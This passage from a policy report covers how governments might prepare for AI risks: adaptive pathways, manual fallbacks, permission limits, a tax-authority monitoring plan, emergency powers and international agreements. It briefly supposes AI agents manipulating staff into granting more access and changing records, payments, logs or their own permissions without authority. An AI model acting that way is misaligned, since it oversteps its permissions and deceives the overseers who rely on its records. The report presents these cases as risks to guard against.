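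Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small a regret has to be to count as "small". They also question whether the method relies on hidden probabilities. The five futures in the tables above, one mild and four severe, illustrate both problems. If officials accept a regret of up to 20, moderate preparation passes in three futures and heavy preparation in four. If they accept up to 30, heavy preparation passes in all five. But heavy preparation does well partly because most of the futures are severe. With four mild futures and the original severe one, moderate preparation would pass in all five at a limit of 20, and heavy preparation in only one.

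Counting futures is therefore a poor way to choose a plan, but the method is more useful for finding what would make one fail. Moderate preparation fails here if it works less well than expected or the severe future is far worse, so a government that chose it should watch for signs of either. Mogensen and Thorstad also noted that the method was too new to have a long record of successful decisions.

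### Adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway sets out in advance what a government will do if those signs appear. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) for decisions such as how to manage water in the Rhine delta. Planners estimate when each measure will stop meeting its objective, which they call its "sell-by date". The date depends on how the future unfolds, and a rough range such as 40 to 60 years is good enough. They then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, showing which other measures the government could switch to at that point.

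In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One replacement would meet them for only about five more years, while two others would do so for a century. Planners can compare the costs of each sequence of policies before choosing the first, and see which choices would rule out later ones.

When a signpost reaches its threshold, or trigger, the government takes a planned action to defend the plan, correct it or take advantage of good news. If the assumptions behind the plan no longer hold, the government reassesses the whole plan.

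Keeping a later option open usually requires some action now. Until 2035, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* includes safeguarding the land that future flood defences will need. If developers built on that land, the agency might have nowhere to put higher defences. Retaining experienced staff also keeps an option open, because a government that lets them all leave may later be unable to reduce its reliance on AI.

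In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to American strategy. They would prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping leaders' long-term options open.

There is little evidence that pathways lead to better results. Haasnoot and colleagues tested theirs on a model of a real Dutch decision, and they quote a warning that watching one plan over time proves nothing unless it is compared with another plan.

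### What the measures cost

The measures below could form part of such a pathway.

| Measure | Outcome it addresses | Main cost | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Enfeeblement | Duplicate procedures and regular drills | Yes, but rebuilding it could take years |
| Training and assessment without AI | Enfeeblement | Staff time and slower work | Yes, at any time |
| Keeping expert staff | Enfeeblement | Salaries and a steady intake of trainees | Yes, but replacing them takes years |
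| Wider tax base | AI-run economy | Possible loss of investment | Yes, by changing the law |
| Wider capital ownership | AI-run economy | Buying the assets, which may lose value | A public fund, yes; shares given to citizens, hardly |
| Decisions reserved for people | AI-run economy | Slower and sometimes worse decisions | Yes, but reclaiming a decision later is harder |
| Limits on AI permissions | Loss of control | Less automation | Yes, within minutes |

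Most of these measures are easier to stop than to restart, so governments have reason to begin at least the inexpensive ones before anyone is sure they are necessary.

### Measures against enfeeblement

A manual fallback, meaning a way to provide a minimum service without AI, has some value even if enfeeblement never becomes serious. It would help in a cyberattack or if an AI supplier went bankrupt, and it would make an emergency shutdown of AI less harmful. The fallback can use ordinary software, such as a program that calculates benefits from fixed rules, and does not have to match the AI system's speed. Someone has to keep that software secure and practise using it.

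In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that such resilience could even give a country an economic advantage, because the advantage depends on AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents. For example, a careful country that gains 8 a year from AI and loses 1 to accidents nets 7, while a less careful one that gains 10 and loses 4 nets 6. However, Jackson's future scenarios are hypothetical, and a country that spent too much on resilience could end up behind.

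Four days a year of practice without AI would take less than 2% of an employee's working time. Schools and professional bodies could also require students to pass some tests without AI, including tests of finding mistakes in an AI system's answers. The US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the training back about a decade later, partly because satellite navigation is vulnerable to attack. It could restart the training because people who knew the method could still teach it.

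Keeping expert staff takes longer to plan. Suppose an agency needs 100 experts, each of whom trains for five years and then stays for 20. Five leave every year, so the agency must take on five trainees a year and has 25 in training at any time. At £80,000 each, the 125 people cost £10 million a year.

If the agency stops recruiting for ten years, the number of experts stays the same for the first five, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. It then falls by five a year and reaches 50 in the fifteenth year, five years after recruitment resumes. An agency that waits for a shortage before it recruits will therefore see the shortage get worse for years.

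Experts also need real cases to keep their skills. The agency could give them a random share of ordinary work to do without AI, which would be somewhat slower but would also provide a check on the AI system's results.

### Measures for an AI-run economy

In the earlier worked example, total tax revenue rose only because the government also taxed income from AI and other capital. A real government would need tax laws that reach that income before companies can move it abroad. It could tax land, which nobody can move, or what people and companies spend within the country. Taxing AI use directly might discourage useful applications along with harmful ones.

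A wider tax base protects public services and people's incomes but does less for their influence, as some oil-rich states show.

Wider ownership would give people income of their own. In the same example, workers lost 35 in wages while AI labour earned 316. A fund that owned a ninth of that AI labour could replace the lost wages before tax. The government would have to buy the assets or require companies to contribute them, and it could lose money if it bought too late or chose the wrong companies.

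A public fund also leaves people dependent on politicians. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. Personal shares would be harder to take away, but people can sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, but many sold them cheaply and ownership soon became concentrated. A government could bar people from selling their shares for some years, though that would hurt anyone who urgently needed the money.

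Reserving some decisions for people protects human influence more directly. The list of reserved decisions would have to be short, because reviewers can properly examine only a few cases a day. It might include changing election rules, detaining someone, using force against a crowd and giving AI systems more authority. These are partly choices about what a society wants, so there is a case for leaving them to people even if AI predicts their consequences better. The case is weaker for a technical question such as reading a scan, where insisting on a human decision could harm patients.

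### Limits on what AI systems may do

Stix and colleagues recommend reducing the risk of losing control of an AI system by examining where it is used, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. A system that forecasts electricity demand, for example, needs to read meter data but not to open circuit breakers. The operator should consider everything each tool would make possible, then grant only the permissions the task requires.

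Governments have begun to give similar advice. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) recommended using AI agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to critical systems or sensitive data, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Nine agencies, including the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), had already issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), on AI in the systems that run physical equipment. They warn that an AI model of an industrial process can gradually stop matching the real process and that safety procedures may be bypassed.

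Limits on individual agents may not be enough. If fifty agents can each switch off 1% of a region's electricity, together they can switch off half of it, so the operator also needs a limit on their combined effect. It should enforce that limit with equipment the agents cannot change.

Permission limits are easy to remove, which is useful if they prove too strict but also makes them easier to undermine. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate staff into granting more access. An operator could require two people to approve any new permission, and make every permission expire after 90 days unless they renew it and explain why the agent still needs it.

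### A pathway for a tax authority

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, names taxation among the areas where public bodies should take particular care with AI. He recommends classifying each use partly by whether people can reverse its errors, and setting triggers that automatically tighten controls. He has not tested this framework, but a tax authority could use it to plan in stages.

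At first, the authority's agents answer general questions and cannot see anyone's tax records. Later they may draft assessments for staff to approve, and eventually settle simple cases alone. Both later stages involve sensitive data, so the authority would have to justify going beyond the Five Eyes advice. From the start, it keeps a group of experts, maintains its older software and has staff handle a random 2% of cases without AI. It aims to be able to restore refunds and basic tax collection within ten working days without using agents.

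| Signpost | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to restore the minimum service in a yearly drill without agents | Four working days | Give agents no new kinds of work and train more experts |
| An agent changes a record, a payment or its own permissions without authority | One confirmed case | Stop all agents of that type from making changes, use the fallback and call in outside investigators |
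| Share of tax, by value, that agents settle with taxpayers' own agents and no person involved | 25% | Have people decide all large cases, and ask Parliament to review the plan before the share rises further |

The first trigger depends on how long it takes to train staff. If the drill takes two days now and gets one day longer each year, it would reach the ten-day limit in eight years. Training takes five years, so the authority has to start it within three years, by which time the drill would take five days. The authority runs the drill only once a year and could notice the change late, so four days is a safer trigger.

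For the second signpost, the authority should compare its records with the banks' payment data, since an agent that altered a record might also alter the log. It can suspend one suspicious agent immediately and wait for confirmation before suspending the rest, to limit false alarms. Mengesha warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that false alarms create pressure to relax standards.

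The third signpost would detect a small part of an AI-run economy. If a company's agent and the authority's agent settled most disputes between themselves, they might develop a reading of tax law that no official or judge had considered. The 25% threshold is arbitrary, and Parliament might choose a lower one for large companies.

The pathway should also let the tax authority give agents more work when the evidence is good. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a mathematical rule that increases or reduces an AI system's authority as evidence about its quality changes, and keeps a tested process to fall back on. In simulations, the rule did not give the system more authority merely because the system expressed more confidence. For the tax authority, good evidence would be short drills and accurate results in the 2% of cases that staff also handle, rather than an agent's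 estimate of its own accuracy.

Xavier suggests reviewing such arrangements every three or six months. The authority will need a protected budget for this, since Mengesha warns that monitoring without steady funding becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning. The authority should also count a cancelled drill as having reached the trigger. Otherwise, managers could avoid paying for more experts by not measuring how long the work takes.

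## Should governments prepare now?

A government can accept that these dangers are possible and serious and still decide to wait. The case for starting now depends on the last three of the five premises set out earlier: preparation takes too long for governments to wait for clear proof, useful measures are affordable now, and governments can take them without doing greater harm.

### Acting too early or too late

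David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change its course fairly easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem cars caused was dust from unsurfaced roads.

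Both sides can cite this dilemma. People who want to act now fear losing the chance to change course, while people who want to wait point out that early plans often address the wrong problem. For example, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for such models during negotiations.

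But some preparations assume much less about the technology than others. A test for one dangerous ability may be out of date within a year, but a doctor who can diagnose patients without AI will be useful whatever replaces today's models. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. Giving an AI permission that expires after 90 days fits that advice much better than banning it permanently or dismissing the staff who used to do the work.

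Premise 3 is most convincing for enfeeblement, because experts take years to train, and by the time a shortage is clear it may be too late to train replacements. Governments can pass laws much faster. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week, though members had little time to examine it. For an AI-run economy, a government could change its tax laws within a year or two, but by then the companies that had gained most from automation would have more money to spend on opposing the change.

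### Waiting for a crisis

Another reason to wait is that politicians may ignore any plan until a disaster forces them to act. Chorev and Predd of RAND similarly argue that events usually set national security leaders' priorities, as when the September 11 attacks reversed President George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. But they conclude that leaders should still prepare, because ideas that seem infeasible today may look urgent and obvious in hindsight.

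In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to global rules. They argue that binding agreements on the most advanced AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States does not want to restrain its own industry, China cannot accept outside inspection of its companies' models, and many other countries care more about getting access to AI than regulating it. A crisis might briefly weaken this resistance. The researchers examined three earlier crises to find out when that happens.

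| Crisis | What governments built afterwards | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Stricter bank rules in most major economies and a new Financial Stability Board | All major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, and strong institutions already existed |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A stronger national response in Britain but little internationally | People trusted the technical experts, but no international body had the authority to act |
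| Covid-19 | Little lasting international machinery | Governments disputed the origin, blamed one another and had a weak World Health Organization |

The WannaCry attack also shows that a warning achieves little if nobody acts on it. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

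Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties before a crisis, in sections that negotiators can combine to suit the event. American officials, for example, had drafted an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries were ready to adopt one in 2016. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping affected countries within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines on both. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

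Three case studies are too few to show how often crises lead to good rules, and an AI crisis could easily resemble Covid-19 more than the financial crisis. In RAND's exercise, participants wanted almost opposite responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack, and real governments might never agree on who was responsible. A government that waits for a crisis also assumes that the first one will be survivable. And waiting could mean never addressing enfeeblement, since a slow decline may never produce a crisis.

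Governments tend to act only after a disaster, but this is a better reason to have plans ready than to do without them, because ministers in a hurry tend to use whatever plans already exist, as governments did after Chernobyl.

### Distant risks and present harms

One objection to premise 4, that useful measures are affordable now, is that they take attention as well as money. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* argued that talk of a future AI catastrophe was distracting people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and disinformation.

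Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but not about how officials divide their time. Planning for Britain to leave the EU without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning, and a new unit for AI catastrophe could likewise take staff from a team investigating biased benefit decisions.

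Governments can limit this problem by choosing measures that address both. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices after Horizon, a faulty accounting program, showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was not AI, but managers who were able and willing to check its results independently might have prevented many of those convictions. The ability to make such checks would also protect an organisation from enfeeblement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly argues that testing whether a model can manipulate people or copy itself also helps governments prepare for criminals who would use those abilities.

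Research on controlling superintelligence has less immediate value, so it does compete with work on present harms, but the sums have been small so far. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. That is roughly 0.004% of public spending. Premise 4 is easy to accept for measures on this scale, such as drills, tests and a few hundred expert posts, but much harder to accept for a public fund large enough to replace most people's wages.

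### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some arguments for preventing extinction would justify spending almost any amount. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, and that a project reduces its probability by one in a billion. The project then saves, on average,

10^16 × 10^−9 = 10 million lives

Anyone can use this reasoning to defend a favourite project by naming a large enough disaster. A government that accepted it would also struggle to choose between projects, because the backers of each one could claim an enormous benefit based on an equally unverifiable probability.

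The philosopher David Thorstad identified another problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He showed that reducing existential risk may be worth much less than it seems, even for someone who values future people and accepts this way of multiplying probabilities by losses. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r on average, counting this century and all later ones. The gain is therefore

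(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century, because the dangers of later centuries remain. Someone who believes extinction is very likely therefore has less reason than they might think to expect an immense future.

One way to avoid this result is to argue that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Some people expect safe superintelligence to cause this lasting drop, but that claim needs its own evidence.

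A case that counts only people now alive avoids Thorstad's calculation altogether, because it does not depend on later centuries. Suppose that a country has 70 million people and that an AI disaster would kill one in a thousand of them. Preparation lowers the chance of this happening over 25 years from 2% to 1.5%. On average, it saves

70,000 × 0.005 = 350 lives

British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. At that rate, the preparation is worth about £700 million, or £28 million a year, before counting injuries and economic damage. This would pay for regular drills and a team of specialists, but it would not justify halting AI development. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think catastrophe is considerably more likely than in this example. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would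 support spending far more than governments do now.

The calculation still needs a credible estimate of how much preparation helps. If preparation lowered the chance by only 0.005 percentage points, it would be worth £280,000 a year. A sceptic could reasonably assume so small an effect, since hardly anyone has tested whether these measures work. This lack of testing is a reason to spend first on measures such as manual fallbacks, which are useful even if the danger from AI never appears.

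### The abuse of emergency powers

Premise 5, that preparation will not do greater harm, is most doubtful for emergency powers such as the "kill switch" that British MPs have proposed. Governments often use broad powers for purposes that few people expected. In October 2008, British ministers used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. Nobody accused the bank of terrorism, but the Act also covered threats to the economy. Shortly before an election, a minister with a broadly worded power over AI could switch off a system that journalists or opposition parties relied on.

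AI could also make existing government powers more dangerous, since a government that relied on it for policing would have fewer officers who might refuse an order. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend safeguards to stop any one leader or faction from gaining control of powerful AI, whether within a company, a country or the world.

Refusing to create a specific power does not leave ministers powerless, however. In an emergency they would probably stretch an existing law, as they did with Landsbanki. Wilkinson and colleagues instead recommend powers with triggers defined in advance and democratic accountability. The Civil Contingencies Act already has one such check, because emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days. A law on AI emergencies could add three more:

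- Ministers may disconnect an AI system from networks and critical services, but may not restrict what people say with it.
- They must publish their reasons, and a judge must review the order within days.
- They may not renew the order without new evidence of danger.

These checks work only if judges and legislators are independent enough to enforce them. Where they are not, manual fallbacks and limits on AI permissions are safer preparations than a new ministerial power.

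### Talk of decisive AI

Warnings that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful might encourage governments to race to build it first. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes different views on how dangerous such a race would be. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which rivals do not know what each other's AI can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period and reduce the chance of a miscalculation.

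Kreps's argument depends on openness, which intense competition would tend to discourage. Companies and governments that believe they are in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress and their accidents. Developing AI quickly without openness would bring the dangers Brundage describes and would not solve the problem Kreps raises.

Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs can be dangerous even if wrong. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres before finding out whether the fear was justified. Another contributor, James Fearon, thinks such an advantage is unlikely because even very advanced AI could not reliably protect a country from nuclear retaliation.

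Officials who prepare for loss of control should therefore be careful how they describe it. Presenting it as a danger to every country gives rivals a reason to share warnings, but stressing that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest may persuade others to build it faster. Measures against enfeeblement carry little of this risk, since rivals are unlikely to feel threatened when hospitals practise working without AI.

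### Large companies and lost benefits

Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost £5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns £10 million. Something similar happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites soon used fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated.

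Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, as California did in SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also have to watch how rules are written, because companies lobby over them. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years. The concern applies especially to the "AI cartel" that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose in the collection on the AI race. Leading states and companies would set standards for keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join partly to avoid being excluded from lucrative markets, but the cartel could use the same exclusion to keep out new competitors.

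Caution can also lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. Suppose AI would save 10,000 people a year in the country of 70 million, through better diagnoses and safer driving. Delaying all of it by one year would mean 10,000 more deaths, compared with the 350 lives that preparation saved in the earlier example. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that killed 70,000 people by about 14 percentage points. If the disaster would kill the entire population, the reduction would only have to be about 0.014 percentage points. The case for a general pause therefore depends much more on the risk of extinction than the case for drills and manual fallbacks does.

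Most of the measures in the previous section would delay benefits far less than a pause would, and some could bring them sooner. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that people will adopt AI more readily if it is reliable, and that a serious accident could turn them against it, as happened with nuclear power in the United States after Three Mile Island in 1979. This supports strict limits where failure would be disastrous and lighter rules elsewhere.

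### What a smaller country can do

A country without leading AI companies can still control how its own hospitals, power stations and ministries use AI models, even though it cannot decide how the leading companies build or test them.

| Outcome | What it can do alone | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Limit AI systems' access to its critical services and practise disconnecting them | Testing models before release and learning about incidents abroad |
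| Enfeeblement | Keep trained staff, test them without AI and maintain manual fallbacks | Very little, though neighbours could share experts |
| AI-run economy | Reserve some decisions for people and tax land and spending | Taxing the profits of foreign AI companies |

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her country of fewer than 300,000 people to be able to cut off access to an AI model in an emergency. She says this must be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Cutting off access would stop local services from using a faulty model, but it would not stop an AI agent abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank. The government would also need a way to run those services manually, or it might not dare to cut off the model.

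A company could decline to sell to so small a market on those terms, so countries have more influence if they negotiate together. Norway plans to make the safety of advanced AI its priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Ministers from the region have also issued a joint statement on overreliance on a few technology providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested going further by making market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed.

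Norway and Finland led a broader appeal in September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release and for reports of serious incidents to be shared. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed dangerous thresholds. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the original signatories, but the United States, China and Britain were not.

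Smaller countries have a reason to do this work before the great powers are interested. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, though the crisis hurt them too. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that willing governments lay the foundations of agreements that the leading AI powers could join later.

### A global framework within a year

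On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. He urged states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news report, which allAfrica republished, mentions no deadline and describes a call to "begin discussions". States could start discussions within a year but would have very little time to finish them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

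Political interest has grown. At the UN General Assembly's main week of speeches in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Within the industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

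The American government's position is a larger obstacle. In September, President Donald Trump promised not to limit AI development and instead signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but these steps might eventually become law, according to its text (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). His meeting with the companies' leaders was meant partly to address Americans' fears about AI, and supporters of both parties have opposed new data centres, so his position could become harder to maintain.

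An accord among companies in one country cannot reassure their foreign rivals. Guterres had warned two weeks earlier that isolated pauses nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But verification is the part of a global framework that China is least likely to accept. Wilkinson and colleagues add that UN negotiations usually require consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing country will accept.

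The most realistic goal for the first year may be an agreement to report serious incidents and near misses, which Guterres also asked for in Barbados. Governments reached a similar agreement within months of Chernobyl, and a country can report an accident without letting inspectors examine its models. Willing countries could start on their own, but their reports would leave large gaps until the United States and China joined, because companies there build most of the leading models.
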